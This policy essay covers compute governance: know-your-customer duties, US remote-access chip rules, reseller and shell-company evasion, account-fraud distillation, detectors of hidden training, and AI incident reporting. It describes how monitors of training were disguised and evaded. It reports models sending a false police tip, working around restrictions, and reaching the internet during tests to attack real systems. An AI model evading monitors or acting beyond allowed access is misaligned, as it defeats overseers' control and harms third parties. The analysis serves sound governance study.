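A bank checks a new customer's identity, finds out who owns the customer if it is a company, watches for unusual payments and reports suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for compute providers, but only for customers who use enough computing to develop the most advanced models. The government would adjust that threshold as technology changed. Providers would keep records on these customers and report high-risk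 ones.

Egan and Heim saw this partly as a way to close a gap in export controls, and thought it more precise than a ban on selling chips. A government can rarely recover a chip once it has gone abroad, but a provider can limit how much computing a customer rents and cut off access at any time.

The threshold matters because even a good check makes mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers. A provider that applied it to a million accounts would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent customers. If the provider checked only customers who rented enough hardware to cross the threshold, and there were 200 of them, it would have to investigate about two innocent customers.

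The Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal had no such threshold for identity checks. American IaaS providers would have had to work out which customers were foreign, then collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. If a customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. Providers could have chosen their own verification methods.

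Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have needed identification programmes. The American provider would have had to make sure each reseller had one, and to end the relationship within 30 days if a reseller failed to comply. A provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it.

Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the reports on training lost their legal basis. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with them. The duties now in force came from export controls instead.

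### Renting chips that a company could not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and repeated this in 2014. If a data centre in Malaysia bought the chips lawfully, a customer in Beijing could generally use them over the internet without anyone exporting anything to China.

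Chinese organisations took advantage of this. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company under US trade restrictions since 2019, had been renting Nvidia's A100 chips. In August 2024 Reuters found public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips or AI services through the cloud. Four named Amazon Web Services, though they bought through Chinese intermediaries. One of the four, Shenzhen University, spent about $28,000.

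Later deals were much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It also described Chinese engineers who trained models on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia, through a company registered there.

These are individual cases, so they are weak evidence of how much computing was rented in total. The providers may also have known who their customers were, since they had no reason to turn away customers they could lawfully serve. Blacklisted companies and military uses were exceptions, and earlier deployments may still cause legal trouble. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, notes that BIS has now made "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status.

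In other cases, the chips themselves are suspected of having crossed the border. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and an unproven allegation that some of the chips went to China.

### Screening by Chinese chip buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first attached a condition about remote users to chip sales to China in January 2026. Until then, its default was to refuse licences for such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, provided the exporter met a list of conditions.

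Several conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. It must also list any intended cloud users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will keep out military users and other prohibited parties. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application.

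Most of this information comes from the buyer. BIS requires an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to test the chips, but it doesn't require an independent party to check the customer list. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of what applicants submit, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. That will be hard to do for the customers of a data centre inside China. The list of intended users can also become outdated after the application, because cloud companies gain and lose customers all the time.

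Oddly, the rule also gave a Chinese company a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, because BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. The company could still rent H200s in Kuala Lumpur from another provider.

Individual licences can impose similar duties in other countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) notes that when the administration authorised chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

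### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the aim was to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau itself says the rule brings remote access closer into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

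The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to certain companies. Those are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries and includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rule does not require a licence to rent computing to these companies.

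"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800:

number of H200s at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The newest chips are more than twice as powerful, so fewer than 350 of them would reach the limit. INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwell chips would be several times over it.

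This threshold is low compared with what Egan and Heim had in mind. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H200s would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that Executive Order 14110 required developers to report. A few hundred chips can still train smaller models or run a large one for many users, and the bureau says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

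The 12 million units may be in one data centre or spread across linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each supply a Chinese company with 400 H200s would therefore exceed the limit on this test only if they were linked. Not counting unconnected sites together matters more for answering users' questions, which any number of separate sites can share, than for training a large model, which works badly when the chips can't exchange data quickly.

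### Whom the rule binds and what they must find out

The duty falls first on whoever exports the chips, but a data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre starts supplying significant computing to a Chinese-owned company after receiving the chips. This applies even if the owner or operator took no part in the original sale. US export rules often ignore small amounts of American content in foreign-made goods, but Morrison Foerster points out that this rule has no such allowance. A Malaysian operator therefore can't avoid it by buying its Nvidia chips inside servers built in Taiwan.

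Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

Under export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre therefore gains little from refusing to look into its customers, whereas the Prodigy ruling had given online services a reason not to monitor what their users posted.

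Data centres and chip exporters also have to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This covers more than the licence test. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H200s. If its parent is in Shanghai, the data centre needs a licence. If a Chinese investor holds 30 percent of the company, the data centre should find that out, but the stake alone doesn't mean the company has a Chinese parent.

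Holding companies make it harder to tell who controls a customer. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 percent of the customer in Singapore. The Shanghai company's economic share in the customer is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), but it controls the customer because it can outvote everyone else at both levels. A provider that multiplied the percentages and looked for a majority would miss that control.

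BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shopper or social media user sees next. This exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which a compute provider usually can't see. The provider can ask the customer and watch for load patterns that don't fit the answer, but it mostly has to take the customer's word.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

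| | January 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Apparently never finalised | In force | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Who has the duty | US cloud companies and, through them, foreign resellers | Exporters of H200-class chips to China and Macau, using information from the buyer | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
| Customers to identify | All foreign customers | Remote users from eight countries; military and other prohibited users | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
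| Minimum size | None for identity checks | None | 12 million TPP |

The November rule applies to exports and transfers of chips, so it appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States. The 2024 identity proposal would have covered a Chinese company that rented computing in Virginia, but this rule probably doesn't. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud access but not entirely abandoned it.

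Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. There is no sign that the Senate has passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 if it doesn't.

### Why resellers weaken identification

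A data centre in Johor might lease 2,000 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which then rents half of them to a software firm in Jakarta with a parent company in Shenzhen. The November rule covers "indirect" access, so the arrangement needs a licence if the data centre knows about it. But the data centre's contract, invoices and identity documents all concern the Singapore company. Only the Singapore company has dealt with the software firm, and it may not have asked about the parent.

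The Singapore company also has reasons not to share what it knows. Its customer list is its main commercial asset, and the data centre could use the list to approach the customers directly. If the company reports a problem, it loses the sale. It therefore has less incentive to share information than anyone else involved, even though it knows the most. Such a company may also be in a country where the American government can't easily punish it.

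A restricted customer can also try several resellers. If each one detects the customer with probability d, and the customer approaches k of them, the chance that at least one lets it through is:

chance of getting through = 1 − dᵏ

If ten resellers each catch 90 percent of restricted customers, a restricted customer that tries all ten still has about a 65 percent chance of being accepted by at least one. This assumes that the resellers make independent mistakes and don't warn each other, so a shared list of refused customers would lower the chance. Without such a list, the chance would in practice be higher than 65 percent, since some resellers check much less than others.

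The 2024 proposal addressed this by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer identification programmes. That gives a large provider a reason to drop careless resellers. It works less well when a reseller has its own resellers, because the provider then depends on one company it knows little about to supervise another.

### What banking shows about shell companies

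A company can pass an identity check and still conceal who controls it. A shell company has legal papers, directors and perhaps a bank account, but little or no business of its own. *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 World Bank study, examined 213 cases of large-scale corruption and found that 150 involved at least one company or other legal entity that hid the true owner.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily people can obtain shell companies. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, these firms should identify a company's real owner. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent did not ask for any.

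The researchers varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' responses. Firms often failed to react to obvious signs of corruption or terrorism. Telling them about the international rules did not make them stricter, but offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less strict. Firms in well-known tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States, perhaps because the havens had faced years of outside pressure.

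The experiment tested firms that form companies, not banks or cloud providers, and many of those firms had little to fear from a regulator. A large cloud company that depends on American chips has more to lose, but it would rely on company documents from the same firms. It also can't always check an official register of owners, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American-formed companies from reporting their owners to the government. British marketplaces have had a similar problem with overseas sellers who register a British company to look domestic.

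Even thorough checks by banks intercept little dirty money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The checks also deter some criminals and leave records for investigators, but a government that copies bank KYC shouldn't expect it to stop a well-funded customer by itself.

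### Fraudulent accounts at API providers

API providers have to identify far more customers than data centres do, and most of those customers spend much less. It is unclear how the November rule applies to a Chinese company that buys tokens rather than hours of hardware, because an API customer doesn't choose how many chips process its requests. Much of the screening depends on the providers' own terms. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2025 that it would refuse companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't serve, including China. OpenAI asks organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its models.

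In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they wanted the answers to train their own models, and that one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third parties to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

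These are the companies' own reports of what competitors did, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it has campaigned for tighter chip controls on China. Still, the reported figures show why checking accounts one at a time isn't enough. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary software developer could easily reach. Anthropic connected them by comparing traffic across accounts, but only after it had answered millions of requests.

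Unofficial resellers let people use a model without an account in their own name. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had used these services for 187 academic papers. So many of the users were ordinary academics, some of whom probably couldn't buy access directly where they lived. If the API provider closes a reseller's account, it cuts off these academics along with any dangerous users, and the reseller can open a new account.

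### Industry's objections

Cloud companies object that identity checks are expensive, especially for small providers, and argue that serious criminals will get through with false documents while honest customers lose time and privacy. This objection is weaker for larger accounts. At $2 an hour, 760 H200s cost about $13.3 million a year to rent, and the most expensive kind of bank review, at $4,500, would cost about 0.03 percent of that. The same review would cost as much as 225 months of a $20 subscription. A threshold like the one in the November rule therefore resolves much of the problem for compute providers, but API providers need cheaper checks and have to rely more on spotting linked accounts.

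The 2024 proposal was also open to the complaint that customers would move from American providers to foreign ones. BIS largely avoided this problem in November by attaching the duty to the chips, so a Malaysian provider with Nvidia hardware has the same duty as an American company with a data centre in Malaysia. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

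BIS released the November rule only days before it took effect and is taking comments afterwards, which Johnson notes avoids most of the normal rulemaking process. Longer notice might have let Chinese companies and data centres rush to sign new contracts, but it could also have exposed problems in the definitions. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. That would make the limit easier to monitor, and an auditor could check the number of chips set aside for those customers without seeing anyone else's records.

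## Can providers carry out safety and incident-reporting duties?

A data centre operator can know a customer's name and parent company without knowing what the customer does with the chips. This rarely matters for a tax, because a provider and a tax office that disagree about a 3 percent charge can check the invoice. But no document settles whether a use of AI was dangerous. A student and a criminal might use exactly the same words to ask how a computer worm spreads, and the provider has to guess what each will do with the answer.

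### What a compute provider can infer

A compute provider can estimate the size of a job from its billing records, and can often tell from the pattern of load whether the customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that during the training of a leading model, tens of thousands of chips should run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but send little to the internet.

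A group of 32,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, needs 90 days to do about 10²⁶ operations. A customer who wanted to stay under a limit of that size could train for 30 days at each of three providers, so that none of them saw more than a third of the total. But each provider would see the customer computing fast enough to pass the limit in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total.

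Researchers have since become much better at telling training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a program to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly labelled about 3 percent of other work as training. A provider could probably do better on a job that lasts for weeks, because the program judged only 30 seconds of readings at a time.

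The method works because training requires calculating how to adjust the model's weights, in addition to calculating its output as in inference (answering a question). This extra step takes about twice as much computation as calculating the output, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A customer can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

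Rahman and Tajdari also tested ways to evade their own program. They slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference and made training look like cryptocurrency mining. For 15 of the 20 types of evasion, the program detected at least 90 percent of cases without having encountered that type before. Its worst results, between 43 and 87 percent, came when the evader had studied an earlier version of the program. It caught almost all attempts to hide training spread across several chips, which is how developers train large models. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses.

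These results also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud customer normally can't change the provider's readings, but a developer that owns its data centre could replay old readings from a harmless job while it trained a model. To address this, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

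Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective disguise was to adjust only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The detector caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once they added a rule to detect a brief dip in power. An inspector would need physical access to use such a probe, and probably a permanent presence at the site. The method hasn't yet been tested on other chips.

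Two other papers describe limits that better detectors won't remove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that jobs from apparently separate cloud customers might belong to one organisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful for regulation, partly because models increasingly gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. It finds no comprehensive framework for governing this inference-time computation.

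Even when a compute provider correctly detects training, it learns nothing about what the finished model can do. It can still support a rule such as "report every training run above 10²⁶ operations", because that rule depends only on the computation's size and type.

### What an API provider can see

An API provider handles the text itself, so it can look for requests to write malware or threats against a school. It can also compare a person's conversations over several weeks if the person keeps using one account and the provider stores the text. It can't see what the person does elsewhere.

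A case in Canada shows how hard it can be to decide whether to contact the police, even after a provider has found and read the worrying text. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's head of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that human reviewers then examined the account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the user but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Owen and Hayes (2026) report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that employees debated whether to refer the case before the company's leadership decided it fell short of the threshold.

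The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed a second account. The company found that account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider the threat imminent, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report the account it banned in June 2025. This shows that the decision not to report the account depended on where OpenAI set its threshold. It doesn't show that the new threshold is right, because a threshold that would have caught a known killer is easy to choose in hindsight and could also flag many other people.

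### Canada's debate about alerting the police

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to send it to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, describes talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would take some of the decision away from the company, but it would also show private conversations to more people.

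The courts may also have to decide whether AI companies have a duty to warn the police. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. Their case depends on such a duty, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but he may have meant a bill the government had already proposed (paNOW, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

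That bill, C-34, would regulate social media and large AI chatbots. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The bill does not directly require chatbot companies to alert the police, but they would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, how often they have done so and in what circumstances. The government could add duties by regulation.

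Interrupting a conversation is much easier than reporting one, because the company doesn't need to know who the user is and a mistake only briefly annoys an innocent user. But interrupting gives little protection against someone who is determined to hurt people and ignores the advice. The bill would also make social media companies keep violent content for a year after removing it, which could help investigators, but its chapter on chatbots has no such requirement.

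Bill C-34 doesn't generally require companies to search for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance*. A company that looks less carefully could therefore have less to report. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had almost finished hearing witnesses by early December and would consider amendments in the new year. Most of the debate has been about age limits and the definition of hate speech.

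### Missed threats and false alarms

The difficulty with a looser threshold is that very few users are planning violence. Let p be the share of users who are, d the chance that a filter flags one of them, and f the chance that it flags anyone else. The share of flags that are correct is:

correct flags = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence and reveal it in their conversations. If the filter flags 90 percent of these people and 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 others, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct. These figures are assumptions, as are those in the table below, which shows what might happen when human reviewers decide which flags to send to the police.

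| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged dangerous users referred | 70% | 90% |
| Share of other flagged users referred | 0.5% | 5% |
| Dangerous users referred | 63 | 81 |
| Other users referred | 500 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous users missed, out of 100 | 37 | 19 |

The looser threshold finds 18 more dangerous people but also sends the police 4,500 more reports about people who weren't planning anything, or 250 extra false reports for each extra dangerous person found. Some people would think that worthwhile if the police only had to read a few pages about each person. It would be harder to defend if officers visited each person at home, especially since a visit can frighten or endanger someone who is already in distress.

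The looser threshold could protect fewer people. If the police could investigate only 1,000 reports properly and chose them at random, they would reach all 63 dangerous users under the strict threshold, but only about 16 of the 81 under the loose one. In practice they would do better than this by starting with the reports that looked most urgent, but only if the reports contained enough detail to rank them.

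### How fines can make reports less useful

The economist Előd Takáts analysed over-reporting by banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Banks have to report transactions that might involve money laundering, and can be fined if they fail to report one that does. In Takáts's model, moderate fines make banks watch for suspicious transactions, but very high fines make them also report transactions they don't find particularly suspicious. The government then can't tell which transactions worried the banks, so it may learn less even though it receives more reports.

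A simplified version shows why. Let c be the cost to a bank of filing a report, F the fine for missing a crime, and q the chance that staying silent leads to a fine. The bank saves money by reporting whenever:

q × F > c, or q > c ÷ F

If a report costs a bank $50 and the fine is $50,000, the bank will report anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a fine if unreported. If the fine rises to $5 million, it will report anything above 1 in 100,000. Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging a fee for each report to make banks more selective.

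American banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the typical large bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 percent of its reports. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the group wants lighter reporting duties. Official figures suggest more use. The IRS's criminal investigators found that the main suspect had a related filing under the bank secrecy law in more than four fifths of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2021 and 2023. But those filings include routine reports of large cash transactions, and the figure doesn't show how many cases began with a report or would have failed without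 one.

AI companies have already filed large numbers of reports. American online services report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI. Amazon did not say where the images came from, so NCMEC could not act on those reports.

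Amazon said that it chose to have its scanning catch too much rather than too little. That is reasonable for cleaning training data, where removing a harmless picture does little harm, but much less suitable for deciding what to send to investigators. The centre did get useful information from other AI companies, so the large total is a poor guide to AI reports in general. A report that includes the account and the time it uploaded an image gives the police a lead, even if it is one of only a few hundred.

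A law on threats of violence could give AI companies the same incentive to over-report that fines give banks. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over a person it didn't report, but a company that reports an innocent user usually risks much less. MediaPolicy.ca notes that C-34 would allow fines of several million dollars. If a regulator fined companies for each missed threat, they might forward almost every flagged conversation. A regulator could instead check whether a company had trained reviewers, followed its own criteria and sent reports that the police could use.

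### Who has to report AI incidents

The American laws on AI incidents have a different weakness, which is that they cover very few events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

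New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect at the start of 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which will also require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws apply to companies as developers of AI models. Google, for example, has duties for models it trains, but renting machines to a customer doesn't give it duties for the customer's model.

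In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on operators of very large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask whether it intended to train such a model and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left these duties out.

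Other rules bind compute providers, but for narrower purposes. Heim and colleagues note that the EU makes operators of all but the smallest data centres report their energy use, and that cloud companies already have duties concerning child abuse images. The November 2026 chip rule requires data centres to investigate certain customers, but not to report accidents. No American law appears to require a cloud company to tell the government about a dangerous incident involving a customer's AI model.

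### How quickly companies notice incidents

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make the company discover it sooner. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

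The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam, but they called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's account of the incident, published that October, described other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. California's deadline probably wouldn't have applied to the Philadelphia tip even if Anthropic had noticed it the same day, because the tip didn't injure anyone or meet the other parts of the definition.

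Anthropic had also been slow to notice more serious incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. The company found these cases in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, which it began only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

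According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later search of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet. One had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Events this rare are hard to find by hand. Even 100 harmful runs would be only about one in every 4.8 million transcripts. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of the transcripts would produce about 48,000 false alarms.

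Anthropic ran the tests, kept the transcripts and was free to read them, advantages that an API provider often lacks. A provider that has promised to delete a business customer's text can't search it months later. The tests also don't show how often ordinary customers' use leads to such incidents, because Anthropic had switched off some of the safeguards that its released models have.

Anthropic has since built a real-time filter, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It blocks a model that tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. This could reduce the delay from months to seconds for incidents of that kind. It might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the model's task was to use real webpages, so its internet access was expected.

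A blocked action also takes less work to review than a police report, since a false alarm only interrupts a test. Anthropic can therefore make this filter much more sensitive than one that refers users to the police. A compute provider could not run this filter without access to the model's actions. The job that sent the false tip would have looked like ordinary inference in the data centre's records.

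## How much AI use would escape through self-hosting and foreign providers?

A provider can tax, report or block only the AI use that passes through it. A customer could avoid a national token tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own hardware, or by buying access from a company abroad. Ugandans similarly avoided their social media tax by using a VPN to reach the same apps. But AI customers who leave their provider usually have to accept a different model or do more of the work themselves, so many may prefer to pay a small tax.

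### The share of use that providers handle

American businesses buy most of their AI from three companies. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on AI through APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Open models account for 19 percent of usage but only 4 percent of spending.

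Those two percentages differ because open models are much cheaper. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the Menlo report, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. The figures fit together:

open models' share of spending = (0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 percent

Even if the American government taxed no open-weight tokens, about 4 percent of this spending would escape the tax. The government would also be unable to monitor 19 percent of the tokens, which matters more for safety than for revenue.

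The true loss could be larger. Menlo's main source was a survey of 400 American business decision-makers, who may not know how many tokens their companies' own machines produce. The survey also leaves out households. If companies produced another 20 tokens on their own hardware for every 100 that Menlo counted, up to 39 tokens in every 120, or about a third, would be out of reach.

Open-weight models have a bigger share on gateways that resell many companies' models. They handled 56 percent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 but received only 14 percent of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). On OpenRouter, another gateway, they received about 15 percent of spending, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Gateways probably attract developers who like to compare models, so these figures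 are a poor guide to the whole market. The figures also count only use that went through an intermediary, which could have collected a tax on it.

An estimate of leakage based on last year's AI use could soon be badly wrong, because the share that escapes can change quickly. The data company Databricks found that open-weight models' share of business token traffic rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November (Blake 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

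Cloud computing is less concentrated than AI sales. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 26 percent, Microsoft's at 19 percent and Google's at 16 percent. American companies, including the smaller ones on the list, have at least 74 percent. These figures include spending on ordinary websites and storage as well as AI.

### Open-weight use is mostly not self-hosting

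A customer who switches to an open-weight model may still use a hosting provider. American businesses spend 89 percent of their open-model money on Chinese models, but an American company can host a Chinese model. For example, the coding company Cursor builds on a Chinese open-weight model and uses Fireworks, an American hosting company, to run the model during part of its training.

| How the customer runs the model | Who can count the tokens | Who can count the hardware hours |
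|---|---|---|
| Through an API provider | API provider | Compute provider |
| On rented machines | Customer | Compute provider |
| On its own machines | Customer | Customer |

Saving money is rarely a good reason to go beyond the first row of the table. Renting a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, at $2 an hour for each chip, would cost about $140,000 a year. That would buy more than a trillion tokens from an API provider at the average open-model price. PayPal's system handles that many in less than a week, but few companies process tokens at nearly that rate. API providers can charge so little partly because they share each machine among many customers and keep it busy.

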